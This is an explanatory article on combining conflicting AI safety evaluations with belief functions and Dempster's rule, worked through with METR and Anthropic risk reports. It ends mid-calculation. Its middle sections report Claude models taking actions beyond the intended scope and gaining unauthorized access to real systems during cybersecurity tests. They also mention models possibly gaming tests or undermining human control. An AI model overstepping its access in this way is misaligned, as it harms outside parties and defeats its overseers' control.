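# Combining conflicting AI safety evaluations with Dempster-Shafer and Fagin-Halpern updating

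## How a belief function records an evaluator's finding

Dempster-Shafer theory, also known as evidence theory, is a mathematical framework for reasoning with incomplete or unreliable information. It gives each statement two numbers instead of the single probability used in ordinary probability theory. The lower number measures how far the evidence supports the statement, and the upper number measures how far the evidence leaves it possible. The function that yields the lower number is called a belief function. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967, and his former student Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Its applications now range from medicine to defence and finance, and include information fusion, the merging of reports from several sources (Pichon, 2025, *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*).

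AI safety evaluations may need to be merged in the same way. Suppose evaluators A and B test a model against the same written safety standard, such as a requirement that it refuse to help anyone build a weapon. A passes the model and B fails it, though neither is certain. A assigns a weight of 0.8 to "safe" and 0.2 to "don't know", while B assigns 0.6 to "unsafe" and 0.4 to "don't know". These numbers are illustrative. Applying Dempster-Shafer rules to AI evaluators is not an established practice.

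The conclusion a reader should draw from both reports depends on the rule used to revise belief functions. Dempster's rule combines separate bodies of evidence, while a later rule from Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern conditions every probability distribution consistent with a belief function. Both rules take belief functions as input, so it helps to state exactly what A and B each reported.

### One probability, or a set of them

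The frame is the list of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Here the frame is {safe, unsafe}, where "safe" means only that the model meets the stated standard. Each statement about the model corresponds to a set of answers. The set {safe, unsafe} corresponds to a statement that is true whether the model is safe or unsafe.

A frame must also be detailed enough to express the evidence. In an example from *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016), the clues at a burglary suggest an inside job, so the detective's frame must distinguish insiders from outsiders. Similarly, if B had found that the model fails only when it has internet access, the frame {safe, unsafe} would be too coarse to record that finding.

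A probability function p gives each answer in the frame a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. If p(safe) is 0.7, then p(unsafe) has to be 0.3. When new evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule revises the probability of a statement X:

p(X | E) = p(X) × p(E | X) / p(E)

Here p(X | E) is the probability of X given E, and p(E | X) is the probability of seeing E if X is true. Applying this rule to a single probability function is called precise conditioning.

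An analyst might start with a probability of 0.5 that a model is safe and run a test that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass. The overall chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The probability that the model is safe rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75 if it passes and drops to 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 if it fails. Gong and Meng (2017) note in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that, with a single probability function, if one result raises the probability of a statement, the opposite result must lower it.

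The analyst needed a starting probability and two pass rates for this calculation, and often there is no good basis for one of them. One response is to use a credal set, which is a set of probability functions that are all consistent with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Every function in the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest and highest values in the set serve as bounds on the probability of each color.

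### Mass, belief and plausibility

A belief function reaches its bounds by another route. It starts from a mass function m, which gives weights to non-empty sets of answers, with the weights summing to 1. The difference from a probability function is that weight can sit on a set of several answers without anyone having to divide it among them. Weight on the whole frame expresses ignorance. In this notation the two findings are:

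A: m({safe}) = 0.8, m({safe, unsafe}) = 0.2

B: m({unsafe}) = 0.6, m({safe, unsafe}) = 0.4

Two quantities follow for any statement X. The belief in X, written Bel(X), is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside X, and so imply it. The plausibility of X, written Pl(X), is the total mass on sets that share at least one answer with X, and so do not rule it out:

Bel(X) = Σ m(Y), over all non-empty sets Y with Y ⊆ X

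Pl(X) = Σ m(Y), over all sets Y with Y ∩ X ≠ ∅

Belief and plausibility are linked by Pl(X) = 1 − Bel(not X), so a statement is plausible to the extent that the evidence does not support its opposite.

For A, only the mass on {safe} implies "safe", so Bel(safe) = 0.8. The mass on the whole frame is also compatible with "safe", so Pl(safe) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. For B, no mass implies "safe", so Bel(safe) = 0, and only the 0.4 on the whole frame is compatible with it, so Pl(safe) = 0.4.

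| Evaluator | Interval for "safe" | Interval for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| A | [0.8, 1] | [0, 0.2] |
| B | [0, 0.4] | [0.6, 1] |

The two evaluators' intervals for "safe" do not overlap, so no single probability satisfies both. Their findings therefore cannot be combined by keeping only the probabilities that both evaluators allow.

When a frame has only two answers, any mass not assigned to a single answer must go to the whole frame. A larger frame can also represent partial knowledge, by assigning mass to a subset of several answers. Pichon describes a country that expects an attack on one of five targets, two cities and three military bases. A message from an ally narrows the target to one particular city or one particular base, but there is a 0.1 probability that the communication link is faulty. The pair therefore receives a mass of 0.9 and the whole frame receives 0.1. Belief that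 the target is one of the pair is 0.9, but belief in that city alone is 0 and its plausibility is 1, because the message does not specify which of the two is the target.

### What the 0.8 measures

On Shafer's account, A's 0.8 is the probability that the evidence is good enough to establish that the model is safe, not the probability that the model is safe. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer explains this with an acquaintance named Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like Betty are reliable 90% of the time. If she is reliable, the tree fell, but if she is unreliable, her statement establishes nothing, because unreliable people sometimes say true things. So "fell" receives a mass of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the whole frame rather than to "did not fall".

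A's finding works the same way. The evaluation was sound with probability 0.8, in which case the model is safe. There is a 0.2 probability that something was wrong with it, such as a faulty grading script, and then the pass is no evidence either way about the model's safety. Shafer adds that the track record behind such a probability can come from similar evidence on quite different questions. In his example, none of the earlier witnesses had told him about a tree. A's 0.8 could likewise rest on A's record with other models and standards, although deriving a mass from actual test counts takes further assumptions.

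A problem with this reading is that the 0.8 does not change after A announces the result, whereas a Bayesian would ask whether the result itself casts doubt on the evaluation. According to *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013; dating from 1987), the two approaches differ because a belief function does not condition on the parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. Laskey constructed two examples that produce identical belief functions but different Bayesian answers.

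The gap can be large. Suppose that only 10% of models of this kind meet the standard, and that an unsound evaluation passes half of all models regardless of quality. The probability that the evaluation is sound and the model passes is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it is unsound and the model passes is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Once A reports a pass, the probability that the evaluation was sound is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The probability that the model is safe is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, because a tenth of the unsound passes go to safe models. This is far below A's supposed lower bound of 0.8. Anyone with decent figures for how often models meet the standard and how unsound evaluations behave should use them, and the case for a belief function is strongest when those figures do not exist.

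### Why "don't know" is not fifty-fifty

An evaluator who has run no tests puts a mass of 1 on the whole frame. The interval for "safe" is then [0, 1], which is vacuous, meaning it expresses no information. An evaluator with good evidence that exactly half of all models of this type meet the standard puts 0.5 on {safe} and 0.5 on {unsafe}, so the interval is the single point 0.5. A single probability function would usually assign 0.5 to "safe" in both cases.

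The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast with coins. One coin is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and its bias is unknown. A credal set gives heads a probability of 0.5 for the first coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the second. The entry also describes a measure of how far the evidence fails to support either a statement or its opposite, which is 1 minus the combined support for the two. This is 1 − (0.8 + 0) = 0.2 for A's evidence and 1 − (0 + 0.6) = 0.4 for B's, the same masses that A and B put on "don't know".

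Splitting the uncommitted mass evenly would turn A's finding into a probability of 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe". But A's tests found no sign of a fault, so no evidence supports the 0.1. Even splits also depend on how finely someone describes the problem, a difficulty that Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, raises against the Bayesian treatment of ignorance. With no evidence, an even split over {safe, unsafe} gives "safe" a probability of 1/2. If "unsafe" is divided into "unsafe through misuse" and "unsafe through malfunction", an even split gives "safe" only 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the model. The vacuous interval for "safe" is [0, 1] under both descriptions.

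Defenders of single probabilities can reasonably reply that their framework does distinguish the two coins, because one more toss barely changes the probability for the well-tested coin but changes it considerably for the untested one. The encyclopedia accepts this but objects that it cannot justify preferring to bet on the coin known to be fair, since both bets have the same expected value. It also warns against using the width of an interval to measure the amount of evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other may supply plenty of evidence and still leave the question open. The warning applies directly to A and B, because their disagreement is different from having run no tests.

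### The link between belief functions and credal sets

Every belief function is the lower bound of a credal set. *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013), written around 1990, states that this set contains every probability function p for which p(X) is at least Bel(X) for every statement X. The lowest value that any of these functions gives to a statement is its Bel, and the highest is its Pl. The set can be constructed by dividing each undivided block of mass among its answers in every possible way. For A, p(safe) ranges from 0.8, when all of the uncommitted 0.2 goes to "unsafe", to 1, when all of it goes to "safe".

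The reverse does not hold, as not every credal set yields a belief function. The problem never arises with two answers, where any interval [l, u] for "safe" corresponds to masses of l on {safe}, 1 − u on {unsafe} and u − l on the frame. It does arise on larger frames. Suppose a model has a probability of exactly 0.5 of meeting standard X and exactly 0.5 of meeting standard Y, and nobody knows how the two are related. The probability that it meets both could be as low as 0, which happens if meeting one excludes meeting the other. The probability that it meets at least one could be as low as 0.5, which happens if the two always go together. These lower bounds break an inequality that all belief functions obey, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*:

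Bel(X or Y) ≥ Bel(X) + Bel(Y) − Bel(X and Y)

The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. The credal set is sensible, but no mass function produces its lower bounds.

Even when a belief function exists, it can lose information. Fagin and Halpern consider three answers, a, b and c, where a and b are known to have equal probabilities between 1/4 and 1/2. The belief function preserves both intervals but not the equality. Belief functions also often cannot represent imprecise probabilities of the form "if this, then that with such a chance", an observation Gong and Meng cite from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This matters for AI evaluation because a test's pass rates among safe and unsafe models have this form.

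Researchers also disagree about whether the credal set behind a belief function means anything. Shafer thinks that for evidence like Betty's it is only a mathematical construct, and he chose the name "belief function" partly to discourage people from reading Bel as a bound on some true probability. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, similarly argues that the lower-bound description is correct but misses the main idea, that evidence can support a set of answers without supporting any one of them in particular. Fagin and Halpern accept two readings. They treat a belief function as a generalised probability when the task is updating, and consider Dempster's rule better suited to belief functions that represent evidence. Smets (2000) blames much of the confusion and error in the literature on calling all these models Dempster-Shafer theory.

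The reports from A and B look more like Betty's testimony than like bounds on a known frequency, which is a reason to try Dempster's rule on them first. But a regulator who asks how likely the model is to be safe wants a probability, and for that purpose it is hard to dismiss the credal set as a mere construct.

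## When two AI evaluations conflict and when they only seem to

Suppose evaluator A passes the model, evaluator B fails it, and their intervals for "safe" do not overlap. The first step, before combining the two findings, is to check whether they contradict each other. They do if each evaluator has evidence for an answer and the two answers cannot both be true. In that case, each evaluator assigns mass to a set of answers, and the two sets have no answer in common. Dempster's rule measures the extent of this conflict with the conflict mass, κ. Because κ depends only on the mass functions, it can also be high when two different questions have been recorded as one and the evaluators do not disagree.

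Findings can appear to conflict for several other reasons, and each has its own test.

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The evaluators answered different questions | Write out both findings in full, including the claim, model version, date, settings and evidence. Could both be true? |
| One evaluator lacks evidence | Would that evaluator's results have looked different if the opposite answer were true? |
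| The results differ by chance | Suppose all the trials had the same failure rate. How often would a gap this large appear? |

### Different questions

A verdict such as "the model is safe" omits which version the evaluator tested, whether the model had internet access, how much information the developer shared, and the elicitation method, meaning the prompts and tools used to draw out the behavior in question. Two competent evaluators can reach opposite verdicts if any of these differ.

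In November 2026, Anthropic made two statements that seem to contradict each other. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it said in a securities filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. The filing relied on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on observations of current models.

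METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had published its own assessment on November 5. Most of its team thought that, as of October, Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, and that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and had interviewed staff, but it had not tried the unreleased models. Its main analysis of a composite benchmark score gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

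METR's "twice as fast" resembles Anthropic's threshold, but the baselines differ. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If so, progress could be twice METR's baseline and still less than twice Anthropic's. The two November statements therefore concern different questions, one about the observed pace and the other about the expected pace. On the observed pace, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data, which is closer to "don't know" than to a denial.

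The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report looks sharper. The public version said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. This is consistent with the public wording, but METR thought that wording understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that the private version also said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2 overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. These views are compatible, much as an interval for a statement can have a low lower end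 and a substantial upper end. The complaint was that readers of the public report could not tell how close the judgement was.

Two figures can seem to conflict when they measure different quantities. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR's figure for how much faster the models are improving is about 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be right. Progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so a speed-up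 of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. The two figures are therefore compatible, although this estimate is very uncertain and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Evaluators can also reach different answers because they have seen different evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to defend. The natural test is to show the less informed side the other side's data and see whether it changes its mind. Outsiders could not run this test here because Anthropic redacted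 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### When one side does not know

"We found no problem" is good evidence of safety only if the search would have found a problem had there been one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. The search would have found nothing in the missed transcripts whether or not anything had gone wrong, so for those transcripts the weight from its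 result belonged on "don't know".

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is stronger evidence that there were no others, because the search was able to find the four known incidents, although four cases are a small test of a search that large.

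Criticism of a safety argument also often amounts to "don't know". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

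Most of METR's criticisms moved weight from "very low" to the whole frame. A flawed survey is no reason to think that the risk is high. B's finding is different because it puts 0.6 on "unsafe", which requires evidence of failure. METR did go further in one objection, saying that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could also add to the risk by greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

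METR's October 2026 review covered another part of Anthropic's work, the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The two organizations therefore agreed on the rating but disagreed about the argument for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based that argument on eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. A reviewer can find one of these claims poorly supported and still accept the overall rating.

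However, METR's agreement should not count as a second test, because evaluators who share evidence can also share its errors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

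Ignorance can also grow while a verdict stays the same. Anthropic kept its August rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models already score near the maximum on a saturated test, so it can no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. In a mass function, the loss of conviction would appear as weight moving from "low" to the whole frame, which the one-word rating does not show.

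### When chance explains the difference

Suppose that one team runs a model through 200 trials and sees no failures, while another runs 60 trials and sees 9. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley published in 1996, turns such counts into intervals. It works as if s imaginary trials had taken place before the n real ones, with an unknown share t of the imaginary trials ending in failure. If k of the real trials fail, the expected failure rate is:

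(k + s × t) / (n + s)

Each value of t gives a different starting opinion, and the model keeps all of them. It is therefore a credal set, and the interval runs from the result for t = 0 to the result for t = 1:

[k / (n + s), (k + s) / (n + s)]

A common choice is s = 2. No failures in 200 trials then gives [0, 2/202], or [0, 0.010], and 9 failures in 60 gives [9/62, 11/62], or [0.145, 0.177]. With no trials, the interval is [0, 1], which is appropriately vacuous. The same calculation yields a mass function for whether the next trial will fail. For the second team, it puts 9/62 = 0.145 on "fail", 51/62 = 0.823 on "pass" and 2/62 = 0.032 on "don't know".

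The two intervals are disjoint, which suggests that the teams sampled different conditions but doesn't rule out chance. The width of each interval, s / (n + s), reflects the range of starting opinions, not random variation in the results. If the teams had seen 5 failures in 60 and 9 in 60, the intervals would also be disjoint, at [0.081, 0.113] and [0.145, 0.177]. Yet two teams sampling conditions with the same failure rate would see a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time.

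A more direct check is to assume that all 260 trials had the same failure rate and calculate the probability that all nine failures would occur in the second team's 60. That probability is about one in 880,000, so chance is a very poor explanation. The calculation assumes that the trials were independent. If the second team got all nine failures by repeating one prompt, they would be evidence of only one weakness.

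Incident rates can depend heavily on test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. With s = 2, the interval for the rate of such runs is [0.200, 0.244]. By contrast, Anthropic's own search of 481 million transcripts, which did not include these runs, found four incidents, or about one in 120 million.

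These results measure different things, so they aren't rival estimates of one failure rate. The institute deliberately enabled internet access and tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. Anthropic's collection included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and only about 2% of the transcripts showed signs of internet access. Anthropic also included other models and searched for unauthorized access to systems, which is a narrower category than any action beyond the intended scope.

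### A failure rate needs a standard

Someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable before a model can be judged safe, even if its exact failure rate is known. That choice can determine whether the verdicts on the two teams' results agree.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | No failures in 200: [0, 0.010] | 9 failures in 60: [0.145, 0.177] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Undecided | Fail |
| 1% | Narrow pass | Fail |
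| 20% | Pass | Pass |

The narrow pass deserves some suspicion, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would still pass all 200 trials about 13% of the time. A regulator who wants that chance to be below 5% needs at least 299 trials without a failure. A standard should therefore state both the acceptable failure rate and how confident the evaluator must be. It also has to define a failure, since nine rude replies and nine sets of working instructions for a weapon would produce the same interval.

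Standards this precise are rare for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the available tests. When two evaluators disagree about a claim this vague, the first step is to check whether they mean the same thing by it.

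### Refining the frame

If the evaluators tested different conditions, the remedy is to refine the frame, which means splitting its answers into more specific ones. Suppose it turns out that A tested the model without internet access and B tested it with access. There are now four possible answers. The model may meet the standard in both conditions, only offline, only online, or in neither. The findings become:

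A: m({both, only offline}) = 0.8, m(whole frame) = 0.2

B: m({only offline, neither}) = 0.6, m(whole frame) = 0.4

The weights are the same as before, but the two sets now share the answer "only offline", so A and B can both be right.

The refined frame also shows which finding matters for a given decision. If the model will run only offline, "safe" corresponds to {both, only offline}. A's interval for it is still [0.8, 1], while B's is [0, 1], because B provides no evidence about offline use. If the model has to be safe in both conditions, "safe" corresponds to {both}. B's interval is then [0, 0.4] and A's is [0, 1], so A's pass gives no positive support to this broader claim.

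A frame also needs redrawing if its answers don't exclude each other. Mowshowitz reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic. According to the list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were due to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a position it later walked back. A misconfiguration explains how the model could reach real systems, but the model's goals may still help explain what it did there. A frame for this question therefore needs to include the possibility that both explanations are true.

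Refinement is easy to abuse because any two evaluations differ in some respect, even if only in their dates, and a developer could use such a difference to explain away an unwelcome result. The proposed explanation should therefore predict a result that a further test can check. In this example, A can repeat its evaluation with internet access. If the model fails, the explanation gains support. If it passes, A and B contradict each other about the same condition.

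Combining the evaluations is harder when no such difference exists. Suppose A and B tested the same version of the model under the same conditions and against the same standard, and each has real evidence for its verdict. Then A's 0.8 on "safe" and B's 0.6 on "unsafe" contradict each other, and no refinement of the frame will reconcile them.

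## Dempster's rule for combining evidence

Dempster's rule of combination turns two mass functions on the same frame into one, even when the evaluators behind them contradict each other. It multiplies the weights, discards the combinations that cannot be true and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again. For mass functions m₁ and m₂ and any non-empty set X, the combined mass is:

m(X) = [Σ m₁(Y) × m₂(Z), over all pairs with Y ∩ Z = X] / (1 − κ)

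κ = Σ m₁(Y) × m₂(Z), over all pairs with Y ∩ Z = ∅

A pair of sets contributes to the mass of X when their intersection is X, and to the conflict mass κ when their intersection is empty.

### The disagreement as a table of products

A and B each put weight on two sets, so there are four products.

| | B: {unsafe}, 0.6 | B: whole frame, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: {safe}, 0.8 | contradiction, 0.48 | {safe}, 0.32 |
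| A: whole frame, 0.2 | {unsafe}, 0.12 | whole frame, 0.08 |

No model is both safe and unsafe, so κ = 0.48. The other three products add up to 0.52. Dividing each by 0.52 gives 0.615 on {safe}, 0.231 on {unsafe} and 0.154 on the whole frame. The interval for "safe" is therefore [0.615, 0.769], and the interval for "unsafe" is [0.231, 0.385].

The arithmetic makes sense if 0.8 and 0.6 are the probabilities that A's and B's evaluations were sound. If the two are independent, both were sound with probability 0.48. But two sound evaluations cannot reach opposite verdicts on the same question, so at least one must have been unsound, and the rule conditions on that fact. A's pass alone leaves the probability that its evaluation was sound at 0.8, but B's contradictory verdict lowers it to 0.615. The probability that B's evaluation was sound drops from 0.6 to 0.231.

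Shafer (1992) justifies the rule more generally with the example of a randomly coded message. A sender picks a code at random, with known chances, and uses it to encode a true statement. Someone who sees only the encoded text can decode it with every code in turn, and each code yields a set of possible answers whose mass is the chance of that code. With two senders who chose their codes independently, some pairs of codes would decode the two messages into contradictory statements. Both statements are true, so the senders cannot have used those pairs, and discarding them is ordinary conditioning.

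Although A and B contradict each other, the combined result leaves only 0.154 uncommitted, less than A's 0.2 or B's 0.4. The combined interval is therefore narrower than either original, and it doesn't show that the rule discarded almost half of the total weight. A single evaluator with mildly mixed evidence could have reported the same three masses, so anyone who publishes the combined interval should publish κ next to it.

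### Agreement, ignorance and order

If B had also passed the model with a weight of 0.8, there would be no contradictions and nothing to rescale. Only the product 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 would leave the question open, so "safe" would receive 0.96, the probability that at least one of the two evaluations was sound. The idea is much older than Dempster's work. *The combination of evidence* (Shafer, 1986) traces the simplest case of belief-function combination to Hooper in the 1680s.

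Weak evidence accumulates quickly under this formula. Ten passes, each with a weight of 0.3, give a combined weight of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. That is reasonable if the evaluations' errors are independent, but badly misleading if all ten used the same grading script.

An evaluator who puts all the weight on the whole frame doesn't change the result, as should be the case for a report of "don't know". But combining A's finding with a report of 0.5 on {safe} and 0.5 on {unsafe} gives 0.833 on {safe}, 0.167 on {unsafe} and nothing on the whole frame, so A's interval of [0.8, 1] shrinks to a single point. An evaluator who writes "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea" therefore removes the ignorance that A recorded.

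The rule is commutative and associative, so neither the order nor the grouping of the reports matters. Adding a second pass of weight 0.8 to the findings of A and B gives [0.906, 0.943] for "safe", whether the two passes are combined first or the second pass is added last. Dubois and Prade (2013) argue in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures* that this symmetry suits parallel sources that play the same role, but that updating is asymmetric because new information does not have the same standing as existing knowledge. By this argument, the symmetry suits A and B, which are parallel sources, but may not suit a regulator who revises a long-held view after one new test.

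The frame also affects the answer. Suppose again that A tested the model offline and B tested it online, and that the frame distinguishes the two conditions. The four products are the same as before, but the 0.48 that counted as conflict on the coarse frame now supports "only offline", which both findings allow. So κ is 0, and the combined interval is [0.8, 1] for meeting the standard offline and [0, 0.4] for meeting it in both conditions.

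Dempster's rule takes more computation on finer frames. Pinto Prieto (2024) notes in *Combining Uncertain Evidence* that a straightforward implementation of the rule takes exponential time in general. A frame that records whether a model meets the standard in each of four conditions already has 16 possible answers and 65,535 non-empty sets of answers.

When κ = 1, the formula divides by zero, so the rule is undefined. This happens if A is certain the model is safe and B is certain it is not. Some software returns 0.5 in this case, which a user could mistake for a finding.

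If A is certain and B is only almost certain, the rule does return an answer, but B's evidence has no effect on it. With A at 1 and B at 0.99, "safe" gets a mass of 1. Dubois and Prade point out that this conclusion is free of uncertainty despite a possibly severe conflict. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticizes the rule's "dictatorial power" in such cases. But the conclusion follows from the premises, since B's verdict must be wrong if A's evaluation was certainly sound, so the mistake was to give any evaluation a weight of 1.

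### A setting in which the rule is exact

Dempster's rule gives exactly the right probabilities for a process that Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulate in *Every pooling rule has its world*. One source supports a claim and another opposes it. Each source independently either has decisive evidence, in which case it is right, or is uninformative. A source's mass is the probability that it is decisive. Since the sources contradict each other, they cannot both be decisive, so the simulation discards any draw in which they are and draws again.

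In 1,000 draws for A and B, both would be decisive in about 480. Of the remaining 520, A alone is decisive in 320, where the claim "the model is safe" is true. B alone is decisive in 120, where the claim is false, and neither is decisive in 80, where it is unsettled. Dividing these three counts by 520 gives the masses that the rule returns.

A decision may require a single probability instead of an interval. The pignistic probability provides one by splitting uncommitted mass equally among the answers that mass covers. Here, adding half of the uncommitted 0.154 to the 0.615 for "safe" gives 0.692. In the simulation, this amounts to tossing a fair coin whenever neither source is decisive. With masses of 0.8 for the claim and 0.3 against it, the formulas give a belief of 0.7368, a plausibility of 0.9211 and a pignistic probability of 0.8289. The simulated frequencies were 0.7359, 0.9205 and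 0.8286.

Tammet and colleagues then measured how much using other numbers as forecasts lowers the score in this setting. Their logarithmic score treats a forecast as a bet at even odds. A forecaster who gives the claim a probability of q stakes that share of their money on it and the rest on its opposite, so the money is multiplied by 2q if the claim is true and by 2(1 − q) if it is false. The score is the average number of doublings per round, in bits. The gap is the true probability's score minus the forecast's score.

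In the table, a is the mass for the claim and b is the mass against it. The middle column gives each formula's result for A and B, and the gaps come from 100,000 simulated rounds with varying masses.

| Forecast | Value for A and B | Gap, bits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pignistic probability | 0.692 | 0 |
| Belief | 0.615 | 0.056 |
| Plausibility | 0.769 | 0.106 |
| MYCIN rule, (a − b) / (1 − b) | 0.5 | 0.162 |
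| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.227 |
| ProbLog rule, a × (1 − b) | 0.32 | 0.295 |
| Plain difference, a − b | 0.2 | 0.565 |

MYCIN was an early medical expert system, and ProbLog is a programming language for probabilistic logic. The gap for belief is small in each round, but after 100 rounds, someone who bet according to belief would have about 2% as much money as someone who bet according to the pignistic probability.

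The simulation generates its outcomes by the same process that makes the pignistic probability correct, so that forecast's gap of 0 only confirms the arithmetic and is not evidence that it works well in practice. The other forecasts are exact in other settings. The MYCIN rule, for instance, is correct when each piece of opposing evidence refutes a particular piece of supporting evidence. Belief has a smaller gap than plausibility here only because the supporting source always had the larger mass. If the opposing source had always had the larger mass, the two gaps would have swapped.

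### When evaluators fit that setting

The setting requires a decisive evaluation to be right. For many safety standards, this is much more plausible for a failure than for a pass. If the standard is that a model must never help anyone build a weapon, a single genuine transcript of it doing so shows that the model fails, but no finite number of refusals can show that it passes. B's 0.6 could therefore be the probability that the failure B observed was real. A's 0.8 would have to be the probability that the tests both worked properly and missed nothing, and evaluators may be tempted to report only the probability that they worked properly.

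An evaluation that is not decisive must be uninformative, meaning its verdict has no connection with the truth. A grading script that passes everything is uninformative, but one that misses only subtle failures is not, because its passes are still evidence against crude ones. Most evaluations work partly, so it may also be wrong to treat them as either perfect or worthless.

The setting also ignores how common safe models are, the same omission that could make A's lower bound of 0.8 misleading. Suppose that half of all models of this kind meet the standard, and that an unsound evaluation again passes half of all models regardless of quality. A safe model then passes A's evaluation with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and fails B's with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For an unsafe model, the corresponding probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. Precise conditioning on the two verdicts gives:

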